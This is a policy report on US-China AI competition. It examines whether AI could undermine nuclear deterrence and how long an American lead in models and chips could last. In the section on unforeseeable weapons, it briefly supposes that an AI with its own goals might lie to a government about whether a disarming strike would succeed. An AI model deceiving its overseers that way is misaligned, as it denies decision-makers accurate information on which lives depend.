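- **Britain in the first.** Mechanisation spread widely because Britain had a large supply of mechanics and engineers. Some of them trained at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.
- **The United States in the second.** Germany had the star chemists, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American productivity surged.
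- **The United States and Japan in the third.** Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, while computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. Japan's output peaked at 71% of America's in the early 1990s.

Japan is the most useful case, because the leading-sector theory implies that it should have overtaken the United States. Kang offers a simpler explanation for why it didn't, which is that Japan had far fewer people and its governments avoided economic reform. China has four times America's population, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China is still further behind the United States than Japan was at its peak.

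Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, objects that the theory works mainly in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. This seems a minor worry for AI, because the same models already write software, design drugs and answer customers' questions.

If Ding's pattern holds for AI, the first country to build AGI may not grow fastest, and growth gaps will open slowly. Ding finds that productivity rises long after a general-purpose technology appears, and Drezner notes that, on this account, power transitions begin decades before power changes hands. In the middle row of the table, the leader has 16 years in total.

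### How far adoption has got

AI has spread quickly through American business since 2023, but estimates of its extent depend on the survey question. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms saying they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business, and the figure rose to about 18%.

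Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise on the newer question from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates a much higher average, 40.7%, for firms with at least 250 employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. This higher figure probably reflects a different mix of firms.

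Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that over half of China's population used generative AI by June 2026. *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026), in the official People's Daily, puts adoption among larger manufacturers above 30%, and Beijing's AI Plus programme aims to raise adoption further. Microsoft estimates that 33% of working-age Americans use AI, which ranks the United States 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

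The Chinese and American surveys can't be used to tell which country is ahead, because they count different people, firms and kinds of use. The United States has many of the best models, but it ranks well behind Singapore (64.3%) in the share of people who use AI.

AI adoption is also a poor guide to growth. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three, which is less than 0.3% a year. Even if its rivals gained nothing from AI, a country with that growth advantage would need about 1,200 years to reach 90% of world output. However, these executives were thinking about the AI of early 2026, and few would have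 been planning for machines that could replace their whole workforce.

### When AI does the adopting

The main reply to Ding is that AI could remove the skills shortage that slowed earlier revolutions. In his cases, the outcome depended on how many people had the skills to use a new technology. A capable AI could supply those skills itself, for example by redesigning a production line and teaching the staff to run it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed Ding's book, ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread.

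Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that adoption in safety-critical fields can lag invention by decades.

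They also doubt that AI can yet manage messy work by itself. When their team had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. That evidence could soon be out of date. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi raise a more lasting objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, arguing that even AGI would not necessarily lead to a truly post-human bureaucracy. If so, people will still have to approve drugs, grant permits and take responsibility when something goes wrong.

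These limits are partly a matter of choice. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to know whether drug testing could become faster, and a government that feared falling behind might waive rules it would otherwise defend. New firms built around AI wouldn't have old habits to change. So the limits will probably loosen, more in some countries and industries than in others.

But a weaker limit on growth helps followers as well as the leader. Davidson expects American AI to teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To keep the United States growing faster than other countries, its government would have to ban such services, and American companies might lose the business to Chinese competitors.

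## Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A rival with a secure second strike could destroy a country's cities, however rich or well armed that country became. The country would have to remove that threat to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In his essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make this possible. The essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint volume from Perry World House and RAND.

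Fearon starts from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and 2% as many as China, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the two countries have little ability to coerce it on issues its leaders care about.

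Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more, and a government fighting for its own survival will accept a very high risk.

Nuclear deterrence gives less protection to things a government cares about less. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state conquer a non-nuclear country, or seize marginal territory from a nuclear-armed one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for superiority that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. It contrasts this with a "strategic monopoly", in which the nuclear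 balance collapses and one state gains complete control over its rivals. Only a strategic monopoly would count as a decisive strategic advantage.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

The most direct way to prevent retaliation is to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them, which strategists call a splendid first strike. Missile silos don't move, so an attacker mainly needs accuracy and speed to destroy them. It would have to find submarines and mobile launchers before it could destroy them.

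Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar. Navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. According to Winter-Levy, AI could combine faint traces of a submarine from thousands of sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors that react to steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up its wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Pimpale says satellites with lasers could also spot a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather, even if it was stationary.

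Undersea sensing could improve too quickly for the submarines now on order to stay hidden. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes this technology advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, sensing would have reached the level otherwise expected fifty years after that submarine's planned retirement. The example is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it considers only advances in sensing, although the same AI could help design quieter submarines and better decoys.

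Navies can already play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or jam an enemy's sensors. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon passes on a suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, it was never good enough for a splendid first strike.

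Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles and are hidden under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. AI is well suited to searching for them because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software trained on pictures of launchers, including pictures from parades in Beijing, could shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bomb.

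*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, lists cheap ways to make launchers hard to find again. A state can hang nets over roads, build decoys, and have its launchers drive faster and send fewer signals. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his argument that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine".

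### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a state has 60 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, 3 launchers survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95^60, or 4.6%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 4.6% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% |
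| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% |

To have a 99% chance of destroying all 60 launchers, the attacker could miss no more than about one in 6,000 on average. The defender can also add launchers. Doubling them to 120 lowers the chance of destroying them all in the middle row from 55% to 30%.

Real failures would not be independent, and this could help the attacker. A single tracking system might find every launcher or none. Suppose it has a 95% chance of finding all 60 and a 5% chance of finding none because a new kind of decoy fools it. An average of 3 launchers still survive, but the chance that none survives rises from 4.6% to 95%. In the other 5% of cases, the attacker faces retaliation from all 60.

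Shared causes of failure can also lower the odds of a plan that looks almost certain to work. In the bottom row, the attacker has a 94% chance of destroying everything. If there is also a 10% chance that the defender learns of the attack and launches first, the attacker's chance falls to 85%. Even perfect aim couldn't raise it above 90%.

An attacker would struggle to find out which of these numbers applied. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. It could practise tracking launchers in peacetime, but its rival would scatter them in a crisis and might use tricks it had kept in reserve. The attacker could never rehearse the whole attack, which would also have to destroy submarines, bombers and silos almost simultaneously.

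Fearon gives this problem a lot of weight. A country can improve its air traffic system by running it for years, but it would get only one attempt at a disarming strike. A simulation could estimate the odds of success only by assuming answers to many of the important questions, and it would be hard to tell whether an AI's forecast was better than a human's or badly misleading. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked on 80,000 Hours whether a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

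Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs total success. Most academics believe that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. The American government has long preferred "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On this view, even the result in the top row of the table might be valuable, because it reduces the surviving launchers from 60 to 3. Better odds might also make American threats to escalate more believable. Winter-Levy considers the choice between these views political rather than technical.

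### Near-perfect missile defence

A first strike would not need to destroy every enemy weapon if the attacker's defenses could intercept the rest. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 with about 300 drones and missiles. Israel said that it and its allies had intercepted 99% of them, but more than half were drones, which fly far more slowly than ballistic missiles. Even at the same interception rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5%.

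A shield against Russia or China would also have a much harder job. It would have to track hundreds of missiles moving through space at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish the real warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within 30 minutes. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. That system might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

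Pimpale thinks cost is the main obstacle to a missile shield, and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always overwhelm the shield. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. A state with much better AI could then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, while its rival still paid the old price for every missile.

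Pimpale's own figures make the case look weaker. A tenfold cut would lower the price of an interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, but his example of a winning shield uses $100,000 interceptors, which would require a hundredfold cut. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 49% and 69% of their money on research, sales and administration. If AI did all of that for free, a rocket would still cost between a third and a half as much as before. To cut the cost to a tenth, AI would have to make production much cheaper too. Pimpale expects some savings there, since a satellite part that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Aschenbrenner assumes robot factories, which could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

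Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A bomb hidden in a foreign city would be a dangerous deterrent, since its owner might lose control of it, but a government with no better option might accept the risk.

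### Interfering with command systems

An attacker might also block the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including early-warning satellites, radars, command posts and the radio links between them. Winter-Levy sees cyberattacks as the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, and the hardest to assess.

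Most cyberattacks would only delay retaliation, because the victim could repair the damage or send its orders another way. The attacker would still need to find the weapons and destroy them during the delay. Even Pimpale, who thinks AI could make a disarming strike possible, doubts that anyone could fully hack the systems for launch on warning, which means firing before an incoming weapon has landed. He thinks AI might confuse or delay those systems.

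States can protect their command systems by disconnecting them from outside networks. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. These codes would not depend on the mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in 2026. Some bunkers in China, Russia and the United States lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock. A hacker would also have to keep access to the rival's networks until the day of the attack, and the rival might interpret the intrusion as the start of a nuclear war.

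Some countries have prepared to retaliate even without a working command system. A British submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which its commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders.

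### Weapons nobody has thought of

AI might also invent a weapon that avoids all these defences. Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of drones the size of mice that slip into a country, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them. He also mentions new science that might let a state deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also allow for "unknown unknowns". In a commentary for LawAI, Goldstein and Salib say they are unsure whether Aschenbrenner is right, but that if he is, the first country to develop AGI could soon be the only one with nuclear weapons.

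Nobody can name a countermeasure to an unspecified weapon, and Fearon compares arguments that rely on such weapons to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he says, people can imagine infinitely many threats but can't protect themselves against any of them. Racing to build such an AI would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with that power.

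Fearon suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes of attack, an AI can't predict the choice, because it lacks the information it would need about the coin. It would also struggle to predict events with many interacting causes, such as the course of a war. Any weapon it designed would still need factories, and people would have to agree on how to build and use it. He makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

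Others think people can't set such limits in advance. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues add that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. In reply to Fearon, they argue that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine, since viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

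This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain. The coin toss, for instance, would not help much against an AI with enough weapons to cover both routes. But people's inability to foresee what a superintelligence could do does not show that it could disarm a nuclear power. That inability would also leave a government with little basis for attacking. If its experts couldn't understand the plan, the government would have to trust the AI's claim that no missile would survive, and an AI with its own goals might lie.

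### Whether the defender has time

Most countermeasures take time to build, so Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there may be "windows of vulnerability" in which a first strike looks more feasible. Lalwani said a jump from ordinary to superhuman AI within weeks or months could "really change the calculus".

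A missile shield or a network of sensors across the ocean would take years to build, and other countries would notice. But a state that already had the necessary satellite images could get much better at analysing them without outsiders knowing. Its rival might keep relying on missile launchers that were no longer hidden.

A secret ability to find a rival's nuclear launchers would be hard to use for coercion. To make its threat believable, a state would have to reveal the ability, and the rival could then move the launchers or build decoys. The ability would be more useful for a surprise attack.

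Fearon doubts that many leaders would think a surprise attack worth the risk. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken one source of restraint, the expected death toll. They would allow an attacker to use much smaller warheads, and he estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Still, a government would need time to test its new methods and change its war plans, and its rival could use that time to adapt.

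### What fear alone does in a crisis

A state can frighten its rival without being able to disarm it. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

Suppose State B's sensors report an attack by State A, but B can't tell whether the report is true. If B's weapons can survive an attack, it can wait for proof and still retaliate. If B believes A could destroy all of them, waiting might leave it unable to retaliate, so it has a reason to fire on a report that may be false. A knows this and has to worry that B will fire by mistake, which gives A a reason to strike first to limit the damage, even if it didn't want a war. B can foresee this too, which makes waiting look even more dangerous.

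In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. An officer who believed that the United States could destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once would have had a stronger reason to treat the warning as real. Weapons that can survive an attack give both sides time to check such warnings. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce incentives for a first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems", according to Katzke and Futerman.

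Fear can also change how states manage their weapons before any crisis. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a worried government to build more warheads and move more of them onto trucks. It might give junior officers more authority to launch, in case an attack cut them off from their commanders. These steps would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of an accidental launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially concerned about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. A frightened state might also try to stop its rival's AI programme by sabotage or attack.

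Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states are more likely to risk using AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed if they doubt their second-strike capability. Their leaders might then receive warnings from systems they don't fully understand. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

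Talk about AI dominance can do harm even if dominance is impossible, because false beliefs can cause these dangers too. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to be careful about claiming that they must race to build a decisive weapon. A rival can't easily check such a claim and may decide it is safer to believe it.

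## How far ahead is the leader, and how long can a lead last?

The time a threatened state has to adapt depends partly on how far behind it is. In late 2026, American AI models are several months ahead of Chinese ones, while Nvidia's chips are about four years ahead of Huawei's. A follower can copy a model much more easily than a chip factory, so the lead in chips should last longer.

### The gap between models

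Researchers measure the gap in months by counting how long ago an American model first reached the level that the best Chinese model has just reached. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. The group finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of between four and 14 months.

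The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

Three months later, the gap seemed to have almost closed. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 57 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (60) did better. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's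 Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

K3 trails by much more on other tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%. British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the best models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimates that it is at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

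The headline that K3 had beaten every American model came from a ranking of front-end coding, or building the visible part of a website. People compare two models' work and vote for the better one. K3 was rated 1,679 and Fable 5 was rated 1,631, which on the usual scale for such ratings means voters would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. K3 did win, but the result doesn't show how long it would need to catch up in mathematics. Stanford University's AI Index gave the top American model a lead of just 2.7% in March 2026, MeriTalk reports, and that figure is equally hard to convert into months.

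Scores also leave out cost. K3 was 40% cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on a test of office work and took nearly an hour per task. A model with a low price per word can still cost more to run if it needs far more words. A country short of chips would struggle to run such a model for millions of workers.

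The biggest omission from published estimates of the gap is models that companies don't release publicly. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) notes that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the true gap is larger than the published one. This could change if Chinese companies stop letting people download their strongest models, as Fedasiuk expects in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026).

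### The gap in compute

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, since AI chips give off a lot of heat. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside.

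The Horinger site in China has an estimated capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

Comparing single sites is a poor way to compare countries, and other measures give very different ratios:

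| What is compared | American figure for each 1 in China |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 |
| Computing power that Nvidia and Huawei will produce in 2026 | 25 |
| All the AI compute available to each country | 7 to 9 |
| Power capacity of all data centres | 2.3 |

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each about a seventh as powerful. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

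Anthropic's paper puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, but its 2026 figure is close to Epoch AI's figure of just under 4%.

China has more compute than Huawei's output suggests because its companies also use American chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies will have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents that year. Estimates of the total American advantage are therefore lower. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one, and Parrack puts it at nine to one.

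The gap between the United States and China is smallest in electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and 24 in China, including data centres that do ordinary computing. China already has many of the buildings it would need if it could get the chips.

### How followers catch up

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how quickly a follower can reproduce a new method. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, but hid most of this reasoning and did not explain how it had trained the model. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek published the model and its training method, which rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer could check.

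**More efficient algorithms** made this possible with few chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, would have cost about $5.6 million in chip rental, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. V3 needed less computing because it used only about a twentieth of its parameters for each piece of text. Moonshot has published a technique, used in K3, that achieved the same performance with 20% less training compute in the company's experiments.

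A published gain in algorithmic efficiency also helps the leader, who can apply it to far more chips. Anthropic argues that compute helps companies find such gains, because they have to run many experiments to discover what works. So more efficient algorithms let a follower reach a given level of capability sooner, but they don't necessarily shrink the gap with the leader.

**Open-weight releases** let anyone start from a finished model. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights within two weeks of its launch. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these releases now help China catch up less than they help everyone else. Any government with enough chips can run a model only months behind the best public one, and nobody can recall the weights once people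 have copies.

**Distillation** is harder to measure. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology.

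The Decoder adds that K3's weak results on cyberattacks fit the accusation. American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, and a follower can't learn much from a stronger model's refusals. But K3 could also be weak at cyberattacks because Moonshot put less effort into them. In either case, distillation requires access to a stronger model, so a follower can't use it to copy one that its owner keeps private.

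**Espionage** has no such limit. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or the secret methods used to train it. Citing a 2024 RAND report, he warns that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. The weights would give a thief one finished model, and the training methods would let it build the next one as well.

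People carry knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed. This probably helps the United States more than China at present. Wang says many Chinese researchers move to American labs for the salaries, the colleagues and the much greater supply of compute. But the AI Index finds that America's ability to attract AI talent has declined. Researchers who go home also take what they have learned with them.

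### Export controls as a way to hold the gap open

In October 2022, the US government stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the machines needed to make them, without a licence. The rules covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

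In December 2025, President Trump loosened the controls by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 is an improved H100 with more memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies could use chips of this generation to build training clusters as capable as American ones for 50% more. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing has reason to limit these purchases because it wants Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips.

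Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in foreign data centres because the controls covered sales but not remote use. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the rule of 19 November 2026 closes this loophole. It also requires licences for shipments to five countries from which chips often reach China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

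The controls have clearly limited China's ability to make chips. Without the best chipmaking machines, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, points out that leaders of Chinese AI companies have complained about a shortage of compute.

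The controls have done less to keep existing chips out. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, roughly nine times the power that Horinger's chips use. As evidence, it cites trade records in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so the gap suggests that servers reach China through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that can legally be sold to China, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price typical of AI servers.

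The controls show little sign of having widened the gap between American and Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models six to ten months behind the frontier at the start of 2025 and later revised this to four to seven months. Supporters of controls reply that smuggling, rented chips and distillation kept China close. Anthropic thinks stopping all three could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

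The new rule is too recent to settle the matter. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. That would be well short of the lead Anthropic hopes for, and only one month more than the gap CAISI measured in April.

Money also limits Chinese companies, so some of the compute gap would probably remain even if Washington dropped every restriction. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

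Export controls may also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American compute advantage in 2027, from six times to 12 times. By 2030, the advantage could be five to 17 times, depending mainly on how fast China expands its own production. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, Rhodium expects an advantage of three to five times.

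### Which leads last

A lead in publicly available models fades fastest. China has usually matched any given American model within a year, but the United States has stayed ahead since 2023 by releasing new models before China could catch up with the old ones. A state that wanted to use such a model against its rivals would have to act within months or keep producing better ones.

The lead in chips should last for years, because a rival has to build factories, machines and a supply of memory before it can catch up. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in data centres fragile, since local opposition, permits and a shortage of grid capacity could slow construction. The compute needed to lead is rising quickly. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projects that, if current trends continue, training a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030. China might then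 be unable to train a comparable model, however good its algorithms were.

More chips should also speed up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If Chinese labs copied nothing, the American lead would then grow by almost 11 months of Chinese progress each year. The measured gap has not grown this fast, so either copying has made up the difference or extra compute speeds up research less than he thinks.

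Compute gives a more direct advantage in deployment, because it determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. The United States would keep this advantage even if Chinese models became just as good, but it would matter much less if American companies and armed forces were slow to use their AI workers.

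A model kept private could give its owner a long lead, since rivals can't download it or train on its answers. But that lead could vanish in a day if somebody stole the weights. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and the United States could run several copies for every one China could run.

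## What did China's 2017 AI plan say about national power?

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan alarmed American military leaders and technology executives, some of whom compared the competition to the space race. DigiChina, a project now based at Stanford University, has translated the whole plan into English (*Full Translation*, 2017). Most of the text deals with economic growth and public services. The State Council presents AI as a source of national power, but it never suggests that one country could use AI to dominate all the others.

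### Where the plan came from

A popular account of China's AI drive begins with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's AI company DeepMind. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the first match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. In a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Graham Allison traces the drive to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat of the world's Go champion.

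The public evidence for this account is thin. Much of it comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government and spoke to the New York Times. According to Quartz, they said the Go defeats played a role in the State Council's ambitions, which is a much weaker claim than Allison's. CNAS (2017) adds that they had helped shape the plan, so they were in a position to know.

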